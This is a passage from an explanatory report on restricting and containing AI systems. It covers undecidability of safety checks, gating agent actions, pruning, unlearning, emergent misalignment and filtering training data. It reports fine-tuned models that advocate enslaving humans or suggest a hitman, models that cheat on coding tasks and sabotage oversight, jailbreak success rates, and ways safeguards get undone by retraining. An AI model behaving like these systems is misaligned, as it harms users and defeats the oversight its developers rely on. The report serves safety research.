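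However, the checker will always refuse some safe programs. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the program never performs the operation, and the checker has refused a safe program. Simple rules also refuse many ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle tested every model in a family of very small ones with the crude rule that the forbidden operation must not appear anywhere. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three internal states to five.

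Another option is to limit how long a program may run. Running a program for its first thousand steps in a sandbox, an environment where its actions have no outside effect, shows whether it misbehaves in those steps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise reports that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI agent will ever violate its safety conditions, but that the question is decidable over a finite period.

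Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle, but this is of little practical use because they have so many possible states. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, which is more than 10^30 for just 100 bits. Pérez-Acle also proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must do about as much work as running the program for the whole time limit. Any faster checker will fail to give an answer for some programs or give a wrong one.

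How much this matters depends on who writes the programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. He then wrote programs specifically to defeat each of eight checkers. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. An honest mistake in a drug designer's script is probably closer to the random programs than to the ones written to defeat a checker. But containment also has to work when the system is trying to get past the checker, and a good record on ordinary code is poor evidence that it will.

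### Whether a specialist is simple enough to check

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting AI to programs simple enough to verify, as engineers do for train scheduling, but rejected the idea because they wanted a superintelligence that could help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They thought such a system would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a programming language able to express any computation. Domain restriction deliberately gives up that breadth, so their reason does not necessarily apply to a specialist AI. CSER argues that even an AI that surpassed people at every routine task would not need to run arbitrary programs.

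However, a narrow subject does not guarantee a simple program. A simple drug-design specialist could be a predictor that takes a molecule in a fixed format and returns the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that it binds to a certain protein. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation and therefore always halts. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs, although there would usually be far too many to test in practice.

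Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears. A "judge" function replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. A simpler version forces any number outside the range 0 to 1 back into it. This works for every input, even if nobody understands the network.

The guarantee depends on how reliably the judge can tell safe answers from dangerous ones. A judge can easily check that an answer is a number in the right range or a list of at most ten valid molecules. But determining whether one of those molecules is a dangerous poison requires knowledge of chemistry, and restricting the answer's format does not make that easier. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

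A theorem prover is a better candidate. Its search may never end, but any proof it finds is finite, and a much simpler program can check it. The operators can discard any proof that fails the check, so they don't need to predict how the prover will search.

A drug-discovery agent that writes and runs its own code is much harder to check, even if it works only on chemistry. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Software can ensure that a language model's reply ends by cutting it off after a fixed number of steps, but an agent's loop may never end, and a judge that approves each reply separately has not assessed their combined effect. Limiting the total number of steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable again, although Melo and colleagues caution that it may still be misaligned.

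The limit also has to cover any program that the agent starts. If the agent analyses laboratory data in a general-purpose programming language, the same language can express the Goldbach program and everything else a computer can do. Telling the agent to stick to chemistry does nothing to change that. Pérez-Acle gives three conditions under which the impossibility result applies to a system:

- The agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time.
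- The rule concerns what the code does, as opposed to how its text looks.
- Every approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check.

A fixed menu of equipment commands would reduce the skill that a drug-discovery assistant needs. If the menu offered no way to write loops, it would also avoid the first condition, since each plan would be a finite list that a checker could go through line by line. A domain restriction that limits the form of the system's actions in this way produces a checkable class of programs, while one that limits only the subject matter does not.

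If the agent does need to write code, operators can use a gate that inspects each action before it happens and can block it. The gate does not have to predict what the whole program will do. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that such a gate can enforce a rule without blocking acceptable behaviour only if every violation happens at a definite point and the gate can detect that point from what has happened so far.

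Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate can cap the total sent to any recipient in a day, because it only has to add up the payments. It cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, since the payment is irreversible and the confirmation may never come. It can enforce a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients only as well as it can recognise personal information, and it can get that wrong. By the same reasoning, a laboratory gate could reliably limit how much of a chemical an agent uses in a week, but enforcing a rule against making anything dangerous would depend on how well the gate could identify dangerous substances.

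### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues, without relying on the theorem, that nobody could fully control or contain it. One of his arguments is that its decisions must be unpredictable. A person who could predict all of them could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

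Even if this is right, containment requires less than full prediction. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if separate software rejects illegal moves. Yampolskiy also argues, drawing on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), that an effective regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates, and that people cannot model a superintelligence. This is a serious objection to controlling such a system in the open world, but a weaker one to a filter that passes only a few kinds of output, because the filter needs to model those outputs and not the reasoning behind them.

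Yampolskiy's argument about isolation is harder to answer. He reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody could keep a powerful AI confined, and cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a system that leaks no information "impossible, or at least pointless". Any useful answer is information, and may influence the people who read it. Yampolskiy had earlier suggested allowing an AI to answer only yes or no, which would leave less room for manipulation. A list of molecules is a wider channel than a yes or no, though much narrower than a conversation. He also makes the practical claim that every security system eventually fails.

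Yampolskiy's standard is very strict, since he holds that safety cannot be partial where human extinction is possible. A safety case only has to show that a catastrophe is improbable enough, and an undecidability proof does not rule out showing this. Yampolskiy also treats control of narrow AI as a separate and easier problem and leaves most of its variants for future work. His worst case therefore applies to a drug-design system only if it acquires the general abilities that its developers meant to leave out.

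## Making a specialist: narrow training, pruning and fine-tuning

To restrict a model itself, developers have to build one that has some abilities and lacks others. They can train a new model on a single subject, remove parts of a general model (pruning), or train a general model further on that subject (fine-tuning). Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that fine-tuning was the usual method and that the most competent systems in any field were general models. Their experiments concern two obstacles to making narrower models. Some skills may be hard to learn on their own, and skills inside a trained network may be hard to separate.

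### Training on one subject from the start

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Each example consists of a few switches and a row of bits. Each switch stands for a simple subtask and always refers to the same few bits. If one switch is on, the network must give the parity of that switch's bits. If several are on, it must give the parity of all their bits together. The network must learn which bits belong to which switch from examples with correct answers.

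In a tiny version, switch A refers to the first two bits and switch B to the last two. For the row 1011, the answers are:

| Switches on | Bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | Odd |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |

A network that has learned A and B separately can do the combined task easily, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd, whereas a network trained only on the combined task has to find all the relevant bits at once.

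The real experiment used 64 bits and four switches with four bits each, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A nearly correct guess doesn't help either, because the parity of 15 of the 16 bits gives no information about the parity of all 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple subtasks and the combined task, and 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

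The proposed explanation is that a network's first layer works out the parity for each switch and its second layer combines the four results. Two-layer networks did learn faster than single-layer ones, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40, against 19). Single-layer networks still did worse when they were widened to have about as many adjustable numbers as the two-layer ones. But even single-layer networks benefited from the simple subtasks, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

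This result is less discouraging for domain restriction than it may sound, because the "broad" training consisted of the parts of the combined task, not unrelated subjects. By analogy, a theorem prover may have to learn algebra before harder mathematics, but the experiment gives no reason to think it must learn politics. Restriction becomes difficult when a prerequisite is something the developers wanted to leave out, such as the programming skill a drug-discovery assistant needs to run its searches.

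Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They point out that, unlike language models, self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. AlphaFold is another strong specialist that did not start out as a general language model.

Specialists that have to converse may be harder to train this way. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on medical or mathematical instructions alone. The models never learned to produce basic language and scored nearly 0%. However, the medical set held only about 52,000 examples, so the failure does not rule out training a competent model on the whole medical literature.

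### Pruning a general model

Developers who already have a general model can try to remove the parts that a specialist does not need. This is called pruning. To decide which parts to remove, Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the network's error on the wanted task changed. The score for a neuron g is

s(g) = | average of (error with g − error without g) |

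They removed the neurons with the lowest scores first. If every skill had its own neurons, this would leave a clean specialist.

To test this, they trained a network on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to remove one family's combined task while keeping the other's. The two families used different bits, so separate parts of the network could have handled them. But training rewards only correct answers, not keeping skills separate, and some neurons mattered for both families.

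Pruning therefore damaged the wanted task too. Another 1,000 steps of training on that task repaired much of the damage. This was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. But part of the mechanism for the unwanted task often survived as well. Even after pruning as much as the wanted task could withstand, Michaud and colleagues could often recover some of the unwanted skill with a little retraining. How much they could recover varied with the network's random starting values, and in some networks the skill was permanently lost.

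A developer who tested such a network straight after pruning might find no sign of the unwanted skill and wrongly conclude that it was gone. A better test is to retrain the network briefly and then measure the skill again.

Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation by adding a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly for a network to spread its work over many neurons. They trained the network further on the wanted task while minimising

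error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

The size of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron contributes too little to the wanted task to offset its penalty, training shrinks it towards zero. After 10,000 steps, the network could be pruned further than before without losing the wanted task, and attempts to recover the unwanted task failed at every level of pruning. This is encouraging, but the network was very small and its tasks had exact boundaries, which real subjects lack.

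### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

Distillation is another way to make a small specialist from a general model. A new "student" model is trained to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's outputs on the chosen subject. Because the student starts with no knowledge, it might pick up less unwanted knowledge than a pruned model keeps.

Michaud and colleagues compared the methods on two more realistic tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning generally needed fewer neurons and examples than distillation or training from scratch, and only pruning could reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

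The second task was to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. They also trained new models of various sizes on Python, some from scratch and some by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did much better than either alternative. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not tune the settings for each model. The comparison also assumes that the developer already has a general model and leaves out the training that model required.

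Choosing which neurons to remove mattered little. After moderate retraining, a model pruned at random did about as well as one stripped of the neurons least relevant to Python. If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, random pruning should have done lasting harm. Its skill at Python was apparently spread widely, at least as far as this method could detect.

The comparison measured efficiency but not safety, because Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit or Python models outside their narrow tasks. A pruned model that had lost all its chemistry knowledge would have scored the same as one that retained a lot of it. The results are good evidence that a company can make a small, capable specialist out of a general model, but they don't show whether the specialist lacks any particular knowledge.

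### Forgetting everything outside the domain

Sasaki and colleagues did measure what their specialists had lost. They started with four general models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and chose medicine or mathematics as the domain to keep. Each model generated varied text, which served as a sample of what it knew. They then trained the model to treat every possible next word in that text as equally likely, while also training it on questions and answers from the chosen domain. A setting λ balanced the two aims:

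total loss = λ × (forgetting loss) + (1 − λ) × (retention loss)

When the model's output was close to random, the surrounding software replaced it with a fixed refusal. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on medicine | Fine-tuned and made to forget the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 42.9% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
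| Harmful requests that succeeded | 2.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded when disguised by a "jailbreak" prompt | 18.1% | 60.3% | 0.1% |

The middle column shows that ordinary fine-tuning on medical examples made all four models more likely to answer plain harmful requests, even though the examples were not meant to teach anything harmful. Adding the forgetting step almost eliminated the harmful answers and kept nearly all the medical skill.

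The boundary between what the models forgot and what they retained was blurred. The Llama model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 18.5% to zero, but its score on easy science questions fell only from 70% to 57%. Many of the questions it could still answer concerned health or biology, which the model represents in much the same way as medicine. The harmful requests in the test were easy to forget because the model represented them very differently from medicine. It would presumably represent a question about poisoning someone with a common medicine much more similarly, so the method may be least effective against the dangers that matter most for a drug-design system.

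The forgetting was also easy to undo. After Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 400 examples of ordinary instructions, about 40% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will train further. Other methods of removing knowledge may fail even without further training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when developers compress a model by storing each weight in 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

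### How narrow fine-tuning can change a model elsewhere

Fine-tuning without a forgetting step leaves most of a general model's knowledge in place. It can also change how the model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025. They published further experiments in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026).

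Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, while the fine-tuned model did about 20% of the time. It wrote, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

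Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so training on programming was not enough to cause it.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not show it either if the user had explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that what mattered was the intent that the answers seemed to reveal.
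- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned.

The models trained on insecure code, by contrast, usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals could miss the problem.

The 20% rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The rate also varies with the model, from almost nothing in weaker models to about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1.

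The form of a question also affects how misaligned the answers are. The model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked it to write them in a code format. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that another copy had produced under instructions to be "evil and misaligned", and the effect was strongest when the test questions closely resembled the number puzzles in the training data. A safety test that looks like an ordinary chat may therefore miss misalignment that appears in a specialist's everyday work, which resembles its training data.

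### How common the effect is

Training on bad advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of good advice did. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are also harder for a developer to notice.

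Real data may be less dangerous than these results suggest. Language models wrote most of the harmful training examples in this research. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

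Some models are also less susceptible to the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, ran each experiment twice with different random settings, and compared the results with models trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to increase with model size (r = 0.67). A developer who tests a procedure on a small model may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold for the full-sized one.

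A company that fine-tunes a model on accurate records of drug experiments probably has little reason to expect emergent misalignment. The risk is greater if many of the records are wrong or somebody has tampered with them. Examples of toxic molecules might be a borderline case. The experiment in which users explicitly requested insecure code suggests that labeling the molecules as toxic and making clear why the model is learning about them would help, but this would need to be tested in chemistry before anyone relied on it.

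Distillation can spread misalignment too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training on insecure code. It produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Developers who distil a specialist from a general model therefore cannot rely on filtering the teacher's output by subject to keep out unwanted traits.

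### Why training on one subject affects others

The best-supported explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it trained on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and they called the most influential one the "toxic persona".

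They then changed these features directly. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature can affect the behaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents, of the kind used in training, for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a general model has learned about many villains from its training text, and an assistant that hands over dangerous code without saying so resembles one of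 them.

If that is right, two subjects may share a disposition more than knowledge. Insecure code and advice about husbands have few facts in common, but the same character could give bad answers to both. A theorem prover trained only on formal statements would presumably have no malicious characters to imitate, while a specialist fine-tuned from a chatbot would have many, even if its developers had removed every dangerous fact.

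Other explanations emphasise the intent that the training examples imply, or properties of the training process. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so they cannot be tested against one another.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly.

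### Preventing and reversing the effect

Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping fine-tuning early would prevent misalignment. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model every ten steps and found no clear point at which it had finished learning to write insecure code but had not yet begun to give misaligned answers elsewhere.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. In seven training runs that led to misalignment, they looked for the last saved version of the model that was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code. These versions had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Developers cannot save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to 3% of its default. This removed about 76% of the misalignment and kept almost 98%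 of the performance on the task.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. This may be compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, since they accepted a small loss of skill in exchange for better behaviour.

Early stopping worked much less well when the training subject was closer to the behaviour being tested. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned on questions about topics such as harm, deception and power. On average, the misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task, and no model could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. Some overlap is expected, because reckless medical advice itself threatens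 human safety. The result still suggests that developers can separate a narrow skill from unwanted behaviour more easily when the two have little in common.

Further training may reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* gives reason for caution about such quick cures, because a superficial difference between the good and bad examples can make a cure look more lasting than it is.

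Domingues and colleagues note that existing methods reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, and that some produce models that pass the standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts. Their benchmark uses more than 3,000 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. A company that fine-tunes a specialist therefore needs to test a wide range of behaviour outside the domain, even if it never intends to use the model there.

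### Building the separation in

If skills become entangled because nothing in training keeps them apart, developers could design the model to separate them from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks called experts and uses only some of them for each input. The method moves hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can later remove. Authorised users get the full model, while the public gets a version with those experts removed, which is almost as capable in general. The reduced model still needed light treatment with an existing unlearning method to match the strongest alternatives, which suggests that some hazardous knowledge had remained elsewhere in the model.

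*Pristine Models* (2026) likewise trains a model to keep unsafe knowledge in a removable branch. It reports that giving a model removable parts isolates such knowledge poorly unless the training explicitly enforces the separation. Developers can also keep the dangerous material out of the training data.

These designs work best for knowledge that someone can identify in advance and that the specialist does not need. A drug-discovery assistant could probably do without a detachable module on computer viruses, but not without its general programming skill.

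How far the separation can go may depend on what makes general models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model's breadth comes from many mechanisms for particular tasks, developers should in principle be able to transfer the ones they want into a strong specialist. If it comes from a single, unified way of reasoning, a specialist as strong as a general model may be hard to create. Their experiments do not settle which is closer to the truth. Even if reasoning is unified, developers could still withhold facts from a specialist, as Drexler proposed.

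## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can withhold facts from a model through data filtering, which removes the documents that contain them before training begins. This avoids having to find the unwanted material after it has become mixed with everything else the model learned, as pruning and unlearning must do. Data filtering still assumes that the filter caught everything and that the model won't acquire the missing knowledge later.

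### Filtering one hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used fairly harmless facts from related research as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Their main concern was open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer cannot monitor or recall such a model after release, so a lasting limit has to be in the model itself.

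Their filter has two stages. Software first searches every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model then checks the rest to separate harmless biology from the hazardous subject. Because the quick term search clears most of the documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

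O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they used a strict filter that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training set. For the final 50 billion tokens, a phase with more specialised text, they used a milder filter that included the second stage.

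Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

| | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
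| Hazard-related questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the hazard-related questions. The filtered models did little or no better than that on the harder version, but they scored well above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. Filtering hardly changed their general ability.

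The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original test, and it was weaker than other open models of its size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modestly capable model from learning a limited amount of dangerous material. Developers of a much stronger model would have more to keep out, and would also have to decide what counts as part of the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing test as their target.

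### How much further training the gap withstood

The researchers then trained the models further on scientific text about the withheld subject. The filtered models' resistance lasted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas other researchers had consistently needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

The effect of harmless further training matters more to a company that only wants to adapt a specialist model to its own work. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models' scores on the hazardous subject did not rise, because unrelated training cannot uncover knowledge a model never learned. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Sasaki and colleagues' forgetting method had a similar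 weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run thousands. They suspect that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The stand-in documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much of that material a person would need.

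Filtering also works better on knowledge than on dispositions. When other researchers removed toxic or otherwise harmful writing from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a disposition such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime can emerge from almost anything. If so, a developer could filter dangerous chemistry out of a drug-design model's training text, and the model could still become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

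### When a document supplies what the model lacks

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could read about the subject even though they had not learned it in training. This is the limit of filtering that matters most for a specialist model.

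The restriction therefore depends on what a filtered model can consult while it works, as well as on what it learned in training. A drug-design model that cannot answer a dangerous question on a sealed computer might answer it easily when connected to an archive of journals. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use for safety cases, its developers cannot base an inability argument on the training data alone. They also need a control argument that covers the archive, the search tool and whatever users paste into a request.

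O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model's help, so the model may add little danger. Their test gives this some support, because they wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. But questions that easy provide little evidence about a model that could combine hundreds of papers, which a non-expert could not do and a strong drug designer would have to do well.

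Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when the abstract contained the answer. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection across the whole range of tests, but no combination of safeguards worked against further training and supplied text together.

Dependence on outside documents can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A laboratory with a legitimate need would get the full system, and the company could withdraw access without retraining the model. This works only while the company controls the model, so it doesn't help once the weights are public.

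### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude. A page about farming may contain a single sentence on disease, and a filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English documents, so a few stray sentences can teach a model something.

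They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

The researchers' largest model trained with the blank markers predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps were wider for larger models. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their scores in other sciences did not noticeably fall, although token filtering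 slightly reduced their ability in biology.

The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After training, it declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it declined ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model was learning to recognise unfamiliar words, which is simpler than judging what is harmful. Refusing on that basis would suit a specialist model that should decline everything outside its domain. Finer distinctions would be difficult, because the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

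Filtering was less durable in larger models in one respect, because they needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The growing factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine a model learned the first time, not how hard it would be to teach the subject later.

### Suppressing a subject during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to increase that effort. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. At every fiftieth step of ordinary training, they used some of the removed documents in an extra step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The rest of the training still taught the model to predict text on other subjects.

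They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to study before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

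Suppression's advantage grew with size, while filtering alone became slightly less durable. At the largest size, token filtering required about 0.23 million tokens, far fewer than suppression did. Suppression also did some damage to biology, though much less than to medicine.

These amounts are tiny. Every model caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest one was originally trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training for longer, the suppressed models kept an advantage over document filtering on medical questions but lost their advantage over token filtering.

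These results are hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though they look much worse, because the studies used different measures as well as different models, filters and subjects. O'Brien and colleagues asked for specific facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical writing on average, which probably improves as soon as a model picks up the vocabulary and style. A developer who says that a filtered model is "hard to retrain" should state which skill the test measured.

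### What slips through

All these methods depend on recognising the unwanted text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Removing far more text than necessary can compensate for such errors, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

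Labelling the training text may also become harder as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford used AI systems much more capable than the models they were training to label their data, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger one to use. A classifier can also recognise text about a subject more easily than text that builds skill in it, and some influential passages may not mention the subject.

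*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) likewise treats good labels at scale as the main obstacle. It favours models with removable parts, which can also absorb related material that nobody labelled. It cites a method that still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, too few for filtering to work.

Even a simple rule for excluding text is hard to apply to a large collection. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, yet the model could still produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get past a cutoff date because some modern documents carry the wrong date and old books acquire new introductions and footnotes. A rule against "dangerous chemistry" would be far harder to apply than a cutoff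 date.

Filtering still has an advantage over asking a model to ignore what it knows. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove the later knowledge, especially when that knowledge relates only indirectly to the question.

### Whether a stronger reasoner could work out the rest

Even with a perfect filter, a model might infer the missing knowledge from the data that remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, although no single training example revealed the city's identity.

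This is direct evidence that scattered hints can reveal a censored fact. But the task was relatively easy, because the model already knew about Paris and only had to match it to a set of distances. Working out something that appears nowhere in the training data is harder, and researchers can study this using models trained only on text from before a chosen historical date.

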